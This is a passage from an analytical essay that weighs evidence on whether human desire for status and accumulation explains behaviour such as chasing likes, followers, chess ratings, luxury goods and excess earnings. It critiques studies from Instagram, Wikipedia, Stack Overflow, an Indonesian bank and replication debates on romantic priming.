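After Toubia and Stephen gave people extra followers, those who had started with 13 to 26 tended to post more, and those who had started with 62 to 245 tended to post less. The two researchers concluded that people with fewer followers posted mostly for pleasure and people with more posted mostly for their image.

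The evidence for this is thin. Each row of the table contains only about twenty people who received followers, so the result for accounts with 62 to 245 followers depends on four people posting more when nine would have been expected to. The table also allows ten comparisons between treated and control users, and none of the differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

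The two motives also overlap. Toubia and Stephen count enjoying a post more because more people will read it as pleasure in posting, but attention from others is part of status. Someone who posts more because she has gained a bigger audience may be enjoying a rise in standing. A learner that treats new followers as a reward for recent posts would also post more.

They then fitted a model of each person's preferences, in which image accounted for about three quarters of the average user's benefit from Twitter. The 2013 version, *Intrinsic vs. Image-Related Utility in Social Media*, also found that image mattered more than pleasure for most users. Image's share is large partly because the model assumes that users benefit from a good image every day but get the pleasure of posting only on days when they post, which was about one day in four.

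The model predicts that about 95% of the users would post less if posting could no longer attract followers. Toubia and Stephen put the average fall at about 5%, which seems to mean five percentage points in the share of days with a post. That would be about a fifth of all posting, so even on this model most people would keep posting without the prospect of a larger following.

### What likes do to the next post

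Follower counts change slowly, but likes arrive after every post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, asked whether people respond to likes as rats respond to food. A rat that can press a lever for food whenever it wants presses faster when food has been coming faster, because it misses more food with each pause. On Instagram, the equivalent of that pause is the time between posts.

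In a simple version of the theory, a person who leaves a gap of τ days between posts bears two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, which costs C/τ, and waiting means missing likes, which costs R̄τ, where R̄ is the average rate at which likes have been coming in. The total is lowest when

τ = √(C/R̄)

If C is 4 and R̄ is 1, the best gap between posts is two days. If likes come in four times as fast, it falls to one day. Lindström and colleagues fitted a model that adds learning. After each post, the person subtracts the two costs from the likes received, compares the result with what they expected, and adjusts both the expectation and the next gap.

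Researchers tested a model in which people learn from the likes they receive, using more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and half on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it did better than a model that ignored likes and gave each person a fixed tendency to post. When an Instagram user's estimated reward rate was high, the gaps between posts were about 18%, or eight hours, shorter than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. A 1% rise in the reward rate shortened the gap by 0.34% on Instagram, somewhat less than the 0.5% that the simple formula implies.

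Money is unlikely to explain the forum results, since few people earn anything from posting pictures of their gardens. Habit is a more plausible explanation. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their learning patterns, and one group hardly responded to likes. The fixed-tendency model described this group much better than the learning model did.

But the fixed-tendency model is a weak comparison because it assumes that how often someone posts never changes. Anything that raises both likes and posting, such as a holiday or a new camera, will therefore favor the learning model. Lindström and colleagues showed that past likes helped to predict the timing of later posts even when they accounted for the timing of earlier ones, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

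In an experiment, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). Since the researchers set the number of likes, neither holidays nor an existing habit can explain the difference.

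The experiment shows that likes work as rewards, but not why people find them rewarding. Participants might have wanted approval, or they might have taken the likes as evidence that their memes were funny and enjoyed being good at making them. Comparing likes with a matched reward that has no social meaning, like the coloured light in the bot test, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Instagram users with more followers got less value from each like, and participants in the experiment who reported more Instagram followers responded less to likes. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that people get used to approval, but it doesn't show that they then look for more.

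### Awards and upvotes from strangers

Wikipedia editors earn no salary and often work under pseudonyms, so money and career can explain little of what they do. Editors can give one another a "barnstar", a picture of a star that appears on the recipient's user page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, took the most productive 1% of 144,120 active editors, left out anyone who already had a barnstar, and drew 200 at random. They gave barnstars to 100 of these editors and tracked all 200 for 90 days.

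Editing fell in both groups, as expected when people are chosen at an unusually busy moment, but it fell less among those who received a barnstar. The paper reports a 60% difference in median productivity (p = 0.001). Its figures are totals of 2.94 times the edits each person made in the month before for those with a barnstar and 2.21 times for those without, a gap of only 33%. The two percentages agree if the totals include that earlier month, because subtracting it leaves 1.94 and 1.21, which differ by 60%. Of the 19 editors who stopped altogether, only five had received a barnstar.

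Other editors also later gave more awards to twelve people in the treated group and two in the control group. Before receiving their next award, those twelve had been no more productive than the rest of the treated group. Restivo and van de Rijt think the first star raised the recipients' prestige, so other editors noticed work they would otherwise have overlooked. The numbers are small, but the pattern is what one would expect from an increase in status.

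Barnstars could still motivate editors through a sense of mastery, since they also show editors that their work is good. But if encouragement alone explained the effect, barnstars should help less experienced editors at least as much. In a follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt gave barnstars at random to editors at several levels of activity. Output rose only among the top 1%, and less active editors who received an award were more likely to leave. Perhaps praise means little from a community one hardly belongs to, and a prize for modest work feels like a natural place to stop.

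The largest recent experiment, Jiang's (2025) *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, tested the effect of upvotes on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Each upvote on an answer adds 10 points to its writer's public reputation, and users gain extra powers on the site at certain totals. Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang gave some of 12,182 users a single anonymous upvote on a recent answer. Those who received one became about 15% more likely to answer again, and the difference lasted at least four months. The effect was largest for people with little or moderate experience and reputation.

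Several explanations other than status are fairly weak here:

- Stack Overflow had closed its jobs board in 2022 and did not open a new one until May 2024, so there was less career benefit than usual in a high reputation. An employer could still look at someone's profile.
- The extra powers mattered somewhat. People whom the upvote moved closer to the next threshold responded slightly more than people whom it had just carried past one, but both groups answered more.
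- An upvote might simply remind people that the site exists. But it made no significant difference to whether they logged in at all over the next three weeks, although those who did came back on slightly more days.

Jiang then fitted a model to separate the wish for extra powers from what the paper calls social motivation. In simulations, the share of people willing to contribute fell to 26% of its usual level without the social motive, and to 84% without the extra powers. However, social motivation in this model includes altruism and the pleasure of helping as well as status. A generous programmer who learns from an upvote that an answer helped somebody has a good reason to write another. Upvotes are also a poor source of approval because they are anonymous.

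### When the count disappears

Companies have also tested hiding scores they used to show. In November 2019 Facebook and Instagram began an internal trial called Project Daisy. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a draft paper that draws on documents from their parent company, Meta, the prototype hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who wrote it. Revenue and user engagement fell, and likes became less important to teenagers.

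The people posting still had all the feedback they had before, so someone who used likes only to judge her own photographs had no reason to change. Teenagers nevertheless came to care less about likes, which suggests that they had partly wanted others to see the number. The fall in engagement is harder to interpret. Fortune (2021) reported a statement by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that some users wanted to see like counts to track what was popular. If viewers use the count to decide what to look at, hiding it would reduce activity even if nobody cared about status.

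Mosseri also said the tests of hiding like counts showed no major effect on users' mental health or wellness, BNN Bloomberg reported. Instagram tried hiding follower counts too, but this backfired because new users look through other people's follower lists to find accounts to follow. After more than two years of tests, the company let users choose whether to hide like counts and left them visible by default, which Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* called an anticlimax.

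Ben Grosser, who has made browser extensions that hide the numbers on social media sites, thinks Instagram's version was too weak to test the idea. *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* points out that hiding other people's counts took six taps through the menus. People who use his extensions tell him they feel less competitive and notice how much the numbers had been driving them. These people went looking for such a tool, so we can't learn much about the average user from their reports. But Instagram's findings come from a company that loses revenue when the counts disappear.

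In June 2024, X stopped letting third parties see which posts a user had liked, though a post's author can still see who liked it. If people had been holding back to protect their reputations, they should then have liked more embarrassing or controversial posts, but *When "Likers" Go Private* (2026) found no such increase. Perhaps few people had worried about who saw their likes, or perhaps they didn't trust the new privacy. The result doesn't explain why people want to receive likes, because it only concerns those who give them.

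Until 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, showed a streak on each user's profile, the number of days in a row on which that person had contributed something. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) compared activity before and after GitHub removed the counter without warning. After the removal, users abandoned long streaks, which became rarer. People worked less at weekends and less often made exactly one contribution in a day. Some programmers who had publicly committed to contributing for 100 days in a row gave up.

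A single contribution on a Sunday does little for the code, but it keeps a streak going. If these programmers had worked weekends out of habit or love of the craft, removing the streak counter would have made no difference. Some may have kept up a streak to look diligent to employers, who do read GitHub profiles. The study also has no control group, and other changes at the time may have contributed to the decline. Still, the activity that declined was the kind the counter had rewarded.

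GitHub removed the streak counter for owners and visitors at once, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing one's own streak from the effect of having others see it. A platform could test these separately by hiding the counter from visitors for some users and from the owners themselves for others. Project Daisy tested only the first of these.

### Records that few people notice

Chess offers a better look at scores without an audience. Most online chess sites give each player a rating that rises after a win and falls after a loss. In the best-known system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the site first calculates the result it expects:

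E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (result − E), where K is a constant and E is the player's expected score. With K at 20, a player who faces someone with the same rating has an E of one half, so she gains 10 points if she wins and drops 10 if she loses. A player rated 200 points above her opponent has an E of 0.76, so she gains about 5 points if she wins and drops about 15 if she loses.

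In *Personal Bests as Reference Points* (2018), Ashton Anderson and Etan Green examined 133 million games and found that players made an effort to set a new personal-best rating and tended to quit once they had.

Most accounts of why people play don't easily explain why a player would stop just after beating her rating record. Almost no players earn money from playing. A rating one point above the old record is no better a sign of skill than a rating one point below it, so a player who cared only about improving would have no reason to stop there. Empowerment doesn't explain much either, since the extra point gives a player no new options. Habit might keep someone playing, but it wouldn't make her stop at a particular number.

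Anderson and Green explain the pattern by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose a player feels each point below her record twice as strongly as each point above it, and has an even chance of winning or losing 10 points in each game. If she has just set a record, winning feels like gaining 10 points and losing feels like losing 20, so on average a game leaves her feeling 5 points worse off. If she is 10 points below her record, winning feels like gaining 20 and losing feels like losing 20, so the average is zero. If she also gets enjoyment equal to 3 points from each game, she would play on when she is just short of her record and stop when she reaches it.

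A personal best can motivate someone without an audience. Some sites may list it on a profile, but few opponents will look. People also try to beat their own times at crosswords and card games they play alone. A theory that people chase scores purely for status has to explain why they do this.

A defender of the status theory could reply that a player's current rating is public, so stopping at a peak keeps her highest rating on display, while another game puts it at risk. This might explain why people quit after setting a record on a chess site, but not after setting one in a solitary crossword. The defender could also cite Byrnes, who thinks imagined approval can trigger Approval Reward too. A player who sets a record alone may feel proud because she imagines how it would look to someone she admires.

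That second reply is hard to test because it can be made to fit almost any solitary achievement. It would be more convincing if people cared less about a private record after learning that nobody they admired thought highly of the game. Until someone shows this, it seems simpler to accept that people work for exact scores both because they want standing and because they set goals and dislike falling short of them.

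### What a public score adds to a reputation

A Hadza hunter also has a reputation, but in a camp of about thirty people, nobody could say that he ranked 4 points above his cousin. His neighbours would have somewhat different opinions of him, each weighing his hunting against his temper, his generosity and what he did last year. A rating replaces these judgements with one number that everyone reads the same way. Many of the effects above depend on having an exact number, because without one there is no personal best and no threshold to cross.

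A public count also lets people show their status without breaking customs against bragging, such as the one !Kung hunters follow. A user can be modest in every post while the number beside her name shows her standing, so others have no boast to tease her for.

Feedback also arrives much faster. Under the earlier learning rule, with its rate of 0.1, a new signal takes about 22 events to reach 90% of its final value. That is nearly two years if the event is a successful hunt once a month, but a little over two days if it is an upvote and someone receives ten a day. The real figures will differ, since nobody knows the right learning rate for upvotes. But if people learn event by event, a setting with hundreds of small signals a week should attach a drive to a new target much faster than village life could. *Young people on social media in a globalized world* (2024), a theoretical paper, makes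 the related point that adolescents now get more feedback from their peers than earlier ways of communicating allowed.

People are also now compared with much larger groups. If the best archer in a group of thirty joins a pool of 100,000 players drawn from the same kind of population, about 3,300 of them will be at least as good as she is, though her skill hasn't changed. On a chess site that pairs players of similar rating, a player will win only about half her games however much she improves. To soften these effects, game companies often sort players into small leagues, which gives more of them a chance to rank near the top.

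Finally, a hunter in a camp of thirty can win the respect of at most 29 people. A follower count has no such limit, and a personal best rises every time a player beats it.

People slow down even when a score has no upper limit. Chess players stop when they reach a record, Instagram users with many followers get less from each like, and in Toubia and Stephen's experiment the people with 62 to 245 followers seem to have eased off when they received a hundred more. But when people want more again, there is always a higher number to aim for.

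Mummalaneni et al. (2026) point out that a platform's long-run success depends on getting people to produce more, which it can do by paying them, giving them recognition, or relying on other users to like and share their posts. Likes cost the company almost nothing. Instagram's experiments with hiding like counts were a rare case of a company testing whether users would be better off with fewer signals of rank. The counts it made optional had been good for its revenue.

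## Does conspicuous consumption show the status drive at work?

A chess player may want a higher rating partly because it shows her that she is improving. Buying a more expensive handbag doesn't improve a skill, so mastery isn't a rival to status as an explanation for buying luxury goods. Quality could still explain these purchases, because expensive things often work better or last longer, and a buyer may simply enjoy them more.

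The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought the quality of goods explained little of what he saw the rich buying. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) he coined the term "conspicuous consumption" for spending on showy, impractical goods that advertise the owner's wealth. According to ProSocial World, an organisation that applies evolutionary ideas to social questions, he also thought people inherit psychological mechanisms that link such goods with prestige. This comes close to claiming that an inherited drive for status can attach to new targets.

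### How waste can carry information

A display of wealth is only informative if people without wealth can't afford to copy it. Biologists make the same argument about the peacock's tail, which takes so much food and energy to grow that only a healthy bird can manage it. A peahen who prefers a splendid tail therefore ends up with a healthy mate. Such displays are called costly signals.

Suppose paying for a handbag lowers a rich buyer's welfare by 2 units and a poor buyer's by 10, because the poor buyer has to give up more important things to pay the same price. Suppose also that the respect people give to anyone they think is rich is worth 5 units to either buyer. A rich buyer would gain 3 units overall and a poor buyer would lose 5. Only the rich therefore buy the bag, and anyone who sees it can correctly conclude that its owner is rich.

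The bag signals wealth because the respect it earns, worth 5, is more than the rich sacrifice to buy it and less than the poor would. If that respect were worth 12, poor buyers would want the bag too, despite its high price, and carrying it would no longer distinguish the rich.

Now suppose a counterfeiter sells a perfect copy for a twentieth of the price, which costs a rich buyer 0.1 and a poor buyer 0.5. While copies are rare, a poor buyer gains 4.5, so the copies spread until everyone has a bag. If one person in five is rich, a stranger carrying the bag now has only a one-in-five chance of being rich. If respect falls in proportion, it drops from 5 to 1.

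| Situation | Gain to a rich buyer | Gain to a poor buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Original bag, no copies | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Copy, while copies are rare | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Original bag, once everyone has a bag | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Copy, once everyone has a bag | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

A rich woman who still pays full price now loses out. She can buy the copy like everyone else or switch to something counterfeiters can't yet imitate. If the new item costs her 3 and a poor buyer 15, she gains 2 and the cycle begins again. Even a signal that works is wasteful for her, since she would get the full status benefit of 5 for free if people could see her bank balance.

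The status drive can also show when people give up their goods. *Blatant Benevolence and Conspicuous Consumption* (Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues, 2007) mentions the potlatch of the Kwakiutl on the northwest coast of America, in which chiefs competed to give away or even burn their possessions. The chief who could bear the greatest losses ranked highest. Chiefs who burned their property evidently didn't value it for its quality.

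### A credit card with the status removed

Modern shoppers' motives are harder to identify, since a man who buys an Armani suit may just like good suits. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, addressed this problem by working with a large Indonesian bank. Only about 10% of the bank's active card customers qualified for its platinum credit card, and new customers needed an annual income above 500 million rupiah (about $35,500). The card was dark purple, with "Platinum" in large letters across the front. It also offered a higher credit limit, airport lounge access and discounts, which customers might want for their own sake.

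In September 2015 the bank phoned randomly chosen gold-card customers and reached 835 of them. It offered them all the full platinum services and credit limit for the same extra fee of 360,000 rupiah (about $26) a year, but some would receive a platinum card and others a new gold card that looked just like their old one. Everyone who accepted got a new card in the post, so the inconvenience was the same for both groups.

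The bank offered 271 customers the platinum services on a gold card, and 13.7% accepted. It offered 281 customers the real platinum card, and 21.0% accepted (p = 0.025). About a third of the demand for the platinum card therefore seems to have depended on how it looked. The bank then called back some of the people who had turned down the gold version and offered them a 25% discount. This raised acceptance by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, half the effect of the platinum design.

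When the researchers surveyed the gold-card customers who had refused the offer, only 1% doubted that they would get the same services, and none reported taking offence. A more serious concern is that the sales pitch may explain some of the gap. Callers praised the platinum card as elegantly designed and said everybody would notice the difference, but they gave the gold card no such praise. Some customers may also have preferred the platinum card because it was purple.

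In another experiment, the bank offered existing platinum customers a more expensive "diamond" card with no extra benefits. It first told some of them, truthfully, that it had recently lowered the income requirement for platinum. Of those told, 41% accepted the diamond card, compared with 22% of the others. This closely resembles the counterfeit handbag case, because richer people wanted a new signal once poorer people could have the old one. But only 93 customers took part, so if the two groups were about equal in size, the difference is about nine people.

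Bursztyn and colleagues also looked at where 2,492 of the bank's customers used their cards. Gold-card customers with the highest credit limit made 11.4% of their transactions in places like restaurants and bars, where friends or colleagues might see the card. For platinum customers with the lowest credit limit, the figure was 6.1 points higher. According to a separate survey, platinum customers didn't eat out more often, so they were probably using the platinum card in place of cash or another card. By doing so, 48% of them gave up discounts or cash back on a different card. The bank hadn't assigned the cards at random, but the pattern is what one would expect if people want others to see their platinum cards.

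### Why is the respect worth paying for?

Someone with no special wish for respect would still have a reason to buy a platinum card if looking rich to a client at dinner might bring in enough business to pay for it. Cannell's account of status as a means to other things would suggest this explanation.

In another experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of 405 online participants to describe an event that had made them proud of themselves, and the rest to describe their media habits. Everyone then chose between gift certificates for luxury clothing and for ordinary clothing. Those who had written about a proud moment wanted the luxury brands less.

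Remembering a proud moment doesn't change what a designer shirt can do for someone's career, so the result suggests that part of what people get from luxury is feeling better about themselves. This fits Byrnes's idea that pride is a faint version of the reward people get from approval, since someone who has just felt proud would need less of that reward from a shirt. However, pride could also be a separate good that makes up for a lack of respect. When the researchers tried a similar exercise with 167 bank customers, demand for the platinum card fell, but the sample was too small for a precise estimate.

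Household spending provides much broader evidence. In 2011 the economist Ori Heffetz reported that goods people rated as more visible to their neighbours tended to have higher income elasticities. Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by 1%. For example, if a family's income rises by 10% and it spends 15% more on cars and 3% more on bedding, the elasticities are 1.5 and 0.3. Costly signalling predicts higher elasticities for visible goods, because people who get richer have more to show.

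Bursztyn and colleagues find the pattern intriguing but point out that differences in taste could also produce it. What people most enjoy once they can afford it may happen to be visible to neighbours. The researchers raise the same doubt about research showing that Black and Hispanic Americans spend more on cars, clothes and jewellery than comparable white Americans. A signalling theorist would say that people have more to gain from showing they are not poor when others assume their group is. The platinum card is better evidence because the bank kept the services the same and changed only the card.

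### Testosterone and status brands

If people want luxury goods because of an inherited status drive, a hormone that affects that drive should also affect how much they want the goods. Testosterone is an obvious candidate. In many animals it rises in the breeding season, when stags grow antlers and male birds sing. In people it seems to strengthen the motivation to gain status, which sometimes makes them more generous.

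Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018), in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*, gave 243 men either testosterone or placebo gel. That afternoon the men compared five pairs of clothing brands, such as Calvin Klein and Levi's, which differed much more in social rank than in perceived quality. Testosterone shifted the men's preferences towards the higher-ranking brand by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.04). It didn't change how they rated the brands' social rank, so it seems to have made them want rank more.

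The men then read advertisements for six products, each advertised in three versions that stressed status, power or quality. Testosterone raised the men's opinion of a product by 0.28 standard deviations when the advertisement stressed status, but made no difference when it stressed power or quality. The researchers defined status as respect and admiration, and power as control over resources, so the effect was closer to a wish for prestige than for dominance.

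Both effects are small, and the first only just reached statistical significance. The men didn't buy anything, and the effect on what they said they would pay or whether they would buy was weaker still (p < 0.10). *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference* (Wu, Zilioli and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier, similar experiment in which 64 men received testosterone or a placebo. It compared cars like Porsches and Ferraris with cheaper Chinese makes. Testosterone changed neither what the men said they would pay nor how quickly they associated the prestigious cars with positive words. But with about 32 men in each group, the experiment had only about a one-in-nine chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, so its result hardly counts against the larger trial.

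If the effect is real, it is a good example of a drive attaching to a new target. Testosterone contains no information about brands like Calvin Klein. The men had learned from other people which brands carry rank, and testosterone appears to have made those brands more appealing. This doesn't prove that the desire for rank is innate, because a hormone could also strengthen a learned desire.

### Is the display aimed at mates?

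Some evolutionary psychologists go further and say that men display wealth to attract women, much as peacocks display their tails. Buss and Foley (2020), in *Mating and marketing*, call mating motives "central to marketing and consumer behavior". Hennighausen (2016) cites research finding that women in many societies care more than men do about a partner's wealth and standing, and that women find a man in a luxury car more attractive than the same man in an ordinary one.

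The peacock is an awkward model for conspicuous consumption, as ProSocial World points out, because he gives his chicks nothing but genes. A man who spends heavily on display may have less left for his children. In experiments with polo shirts, people expected men who wore a large luxury logo to be more interested in brief affairs and to invest less in their children than men who wore a small one. Men said they were most likely to wear the large logo when competing for dominance or looking for a sexual partner, and least likely to wear it to meet their future in-laws. These answers show that people associate showy clothes with courtship, but not that courtship is why people buy them.

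Griskevicius and colleagues tested the motive by trying to induce it. Some of the 159 students in their first experiment looked at photographs of attractive people of the opposite sex, chose one and wrote about a perfect first date. The others looked at a street scene and wrote about ideal weather for a walk. All of them then imagined having $5,000 in the bank and said how much they would spend on a car, a watch, a phone, a dinner for friends and a holiday in Europe. The 89 men said they would spend more after thinking about a date, by about 0.42 standard deviations (p = 0.053). The women didn't, but they offered more hours of volunteer work.

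A second experiment, which included 73 men, replaced the photographs with a romantic story and added dull purchases such as tile cleaner and headache tablets. The men who read the story wanted to spend more on the showy items, by about 0.52 standard deviations (p = 0.031), and less on the dull ones (p = 0.048). In 2011, Sundie, Kenrick and colleagues reported that the effect came from men who preferred short-term relationships.

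The pattern matches the theory, but the evidence for it is weak. The groups were small, the money was imaginary, and all three p-values for the men are close to 0.05, the usual threshold for publishing a finding. Several values that close to the threshold can mean that researchers tried more analyses than they reported.

### The attempt to reproduce it

Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues (2015), in *Romance, risk, and replication*, collected 43 effects of romantic cues on spending and risk-taking from 15 articles, including the one by Griskevicius and colleagues. If researchers publish all their results, small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. In this collection the smaller studies reported much larger effects, which suggests that disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers also ran eight experiments to repeat earlier ones, and none gave a significant result (Replicability-Index,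 *Replicability Report No.2*, 2016).

| Test of romantic cues | People | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Griskevicius and colleagues, men's showy spending, photographs | 89 men | 0.42 |
| Griskevicius and colleagues, men's showy spending, story | 73 men | 0.52 |
| Earlier experiments on sexual risk-taking and gambling | about a third as many as in the repeat | about 0.8 |
| Repeat by Shanks and colleagues | 235 | about 0 |
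| Preregistered experiment by Shanks and colleagues, loss aversion | 444 | no difference |

The preregistered experiment, whose plan the researchers published in advance, had 650 participants, 444 of them in the two groups in the table. But it measured how much people dislike losses, not how much they would spend on a watch. The evidence against the spending effect comes from the smaller replications and the signs of selective reporting.

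In a 2018 reply, Sundie, Kenrick and two colleagues argued that romantic cues work only in the right context. Most of the original participants were young undergraduates, whereas some of the new ones were as old as 60 and some weren't heterosexual. Sundie and her colleagues also objected to the choice of 43 effects. When they pooled all 144 effects from the same articles, they saw little sign of missing results.

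Shanks and Vadillo (2019), in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*, answered both points. Leaving out older or non-heterosexual participants didn't change the results they re-examined, and seven of the 15 original articles hadn't mentioned screening for sexual orientation either. Many of the 144 effects were outcomes that the original researchers had expected not to change, such as judgments of a line's length in a control task. Researchers have no reason to hide a null result they predicted, so adding such results makes a biased literature look less biased.

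Shanks and Vadillo simulated this process. They set the true effect to zero, kept only the significant results from a large batch of simulated experiments, and mixed these with 100 unselected ones. A standard test detected the bias in only 32% of runs. When they applied a model that allows for missing results to the 144 real effects, the average effect fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

The other side's own analysis also implied that the original experiments had about a 37% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. At that rate, 43 experiments should give about 16 significant results, yet almost all of the published ones were significant. A writer in Discover thought this was more likely due to the researchers' own biases, and a scientific culture that rewards positive results, than to dishonesty.

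The corrected average of 0.12 is above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.19. It mixes spending with risk-taking and control tasks, so it isn't an estimate of how much romance affects luxury shopping. But if the effect on shopping were that small, a study would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of finding it. The first experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues had about 45 men per group.

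*Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women* (Dolan, 2025) describes new experiments in which romantic cues made men more reluctant than women to abandon a bad investment. This is a different behaviour, so the finding doesn't restore support for the claim about luxury goods.

Women buy luxury goods too, which is a further problem for the idea that display is mainly male courtship. One proposal is that women use expensive handbags to warn rivals that their partners are devoted to them. FORRT's *Conspicuous Consumption, Relationships, and Rivals*, an entry in a database of replications, records one failed attempt to reproduce this. In that direct replication, people thought a partner slightly more devoted when the woman's things were not designer goods.

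### Wanting rank without wanting a mate

The failed replications count against a proximate claim, that thoughts of romance make men spend money to show off. They have little bearing on the ultimate claim, that the desire for status spread because high-status men had more children. That claim rests on separate evidence, such as von Rueden and Jaeggi's. A man could inherit a desire for respect from ancestors whose status helped them find wives, and buy a platinum card to gain respect without thinking about women.

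The evidence that people pay for visible rank is much stronger. Indonesian bank customers spent their own money on it in a comparison that kept the practical benefits the same. Their average age was 47, when one wouldn't expect courtship to matter most. The researchers found hints that younger customers cared more about the look of the card, as the mating account would predict, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A bank could test that account directly by repeating the offer with several thousand customers and comparing single people with married people of the same age and income.

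## Why do people collect and accumulate beyond any use?

A platinum card impresses only the people who see it, but people also keep many possessions out of sight. They leave money untouched for decades, buy books they never open and keep boxes of old toys in the attic. Perhaps they find having more rewarding in itself, which would make acquisitiveness a separate drive. Or they may be seeking respect, preparing for hard times, or failing to throw things away.

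The Hadza trading experiment doesn't settle this, because it tested attachment to things people already had, not the desire for more. The most direct experiment on that desire used chocolate.

### Working for chocolate nobody will eat

It is hard to say when someone has earned too much, because extra money could pay for retirement, an emergency or the children. An experiment in *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) removed these reasons to keep earning. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood (*Why You're Working Too Hard*, Chicago Booth Review, 2013). High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses and low earners one for every 120. Participants could eat their chocolates afterwards but knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers home.

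| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Presses needed for one chocolate | 20 | 120 |
| Chocolates earned, on average | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Presses this took | about 214 | about 300 |
| Presses needed for four chocolates | 80 | 480 |

The high earners ate only 4.3 of their chocolates, close to the four that a separate group, who only heard the procedure described, thought would be best. A high earner could have stopped after 80 presses and enjoyed the music, but the average high earner made well over twice as many presses. Hsee and his colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough.

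Two further experiments support this interpretation. In one, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises they listened to. When they reached 12 chocolates, the researchers told some of them that they could earn no more but could still listen to the noise. These people worked less than those without a limit and rated themselves happier, so they evidently hadn't been pressing the button for fun.

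In the other experiment, people earned jokes and then had three minutes to get through them all, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number was about 6.6. People who started work straight away earned 11.3, while those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier.

This accumulation doesn't require a desire to own things. Where a day's work brings in barely enough, people who stop when they are tired behave the same as people who stop when they have enough, so selection could hardly have favoured one rule over the other. Hanson makes the same kind of argument about the smell and feel of water. The low earners were in this position, since they stopped at 2.5 chocolates, fewer than the four that people thought best. Working until tired left people with uneaten chocolate only when each press earned six times as much.

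Hsee and his colleagues suggest that overearning is an evolutionary holdover from times when people accumulated resources to survive. They offer this as speculation, and their experiments don't test it. The idea also fits mobile foragers badly, since they accumulate little.

A later set of experiments, *When enough is not enough*, gives somewhat more evidence of a lasting desire for more. In a laboratory study of 153 people, greedier participants overearned more. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that they did so because they thought it more important to pursue wealth, not because they minded the work less. Inattention alone would not easily explain why greed predicts overearning. But people can learn to value wealth, so the finding doesn't show that the desire is inherited. In another laboratory study, people seemed to learn from having overearned before, which would be surprising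 if the urge were very strong.

### Is money a tool or a drug?

Someone who has eaten four chocolates may not want a fifth, but rich people often keep wanting more money. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask why money motivates people so strongly when it is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a specific appetite for it. They offer two explanations.

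In Tool Theory, people want money only for what it can get them, much as they want a screwdriver for turning screws. In Drug Theory, money also sets off an older motive directly, without providing the benefit the motive evolved for. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but contains no sugar. An erotic story does something similar through the reader's understanding, since printed words don't look like anything that aroused our ancestors. Lea and Webley call such things "cognitive drugs" and think money is one of them.

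One of Lea and Webley's arguments comes from brain imaging. In an experiment led by McClure, the offer of an immediate payment activated parts of the brain associated with immediate reward. The payment was a voucher for an online bookshop, so the books would arrive only days later. Lea and Webley argue that if people wanted money only for what it buys, their brains should have treated the voucher as a delayed reward.

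But the learning rule described earlier predicts the same result. A voucher that has often led to good things acquires learned value, and the brain can respond to it at once, as it does to the rustle of a sweet wrapper. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought money worked like this. He argued that money keeps its appeal whichever reward a person lacks, because it accompanies so many of them. A full stomach therefore reduces the wish for food but has little effect on the wish for money, which could still pay for a house or a holiday. Skinner's account explains, without assuming a special instinct, why people seldom feel they have enough money.

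Lea and Webley class Skinner's account as a Drug Theory, though they accept that a cognitive psychologist would see the token as a means to an end and call it a Tool Theory. If the same mechanism can be classed either way, it is hard to say what evidence would favour one theory over the other. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a commentary printed with the article, objects that the distinction is too loose to reveal much about money, because it is just as unclear for sex, food and actual drugs. It adds that problem gamblers seem to resemble drug addicts quite literally. In another commentary, *What good are facts?* (2006), Ainslie agrees that money has an emotional value beyond the goods it buys, but sees no need to trace this to older instincts.

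The two instincts Lea and Webley propose are trading, which they derive from the exchange of favours, and playing with objects. Neither is an urge to pile things up. So even if Drug Theory is right, money would be an example of instincts attaching to a new target, but not evidence for a drive to accumulate.

### Hoarding after brain damage

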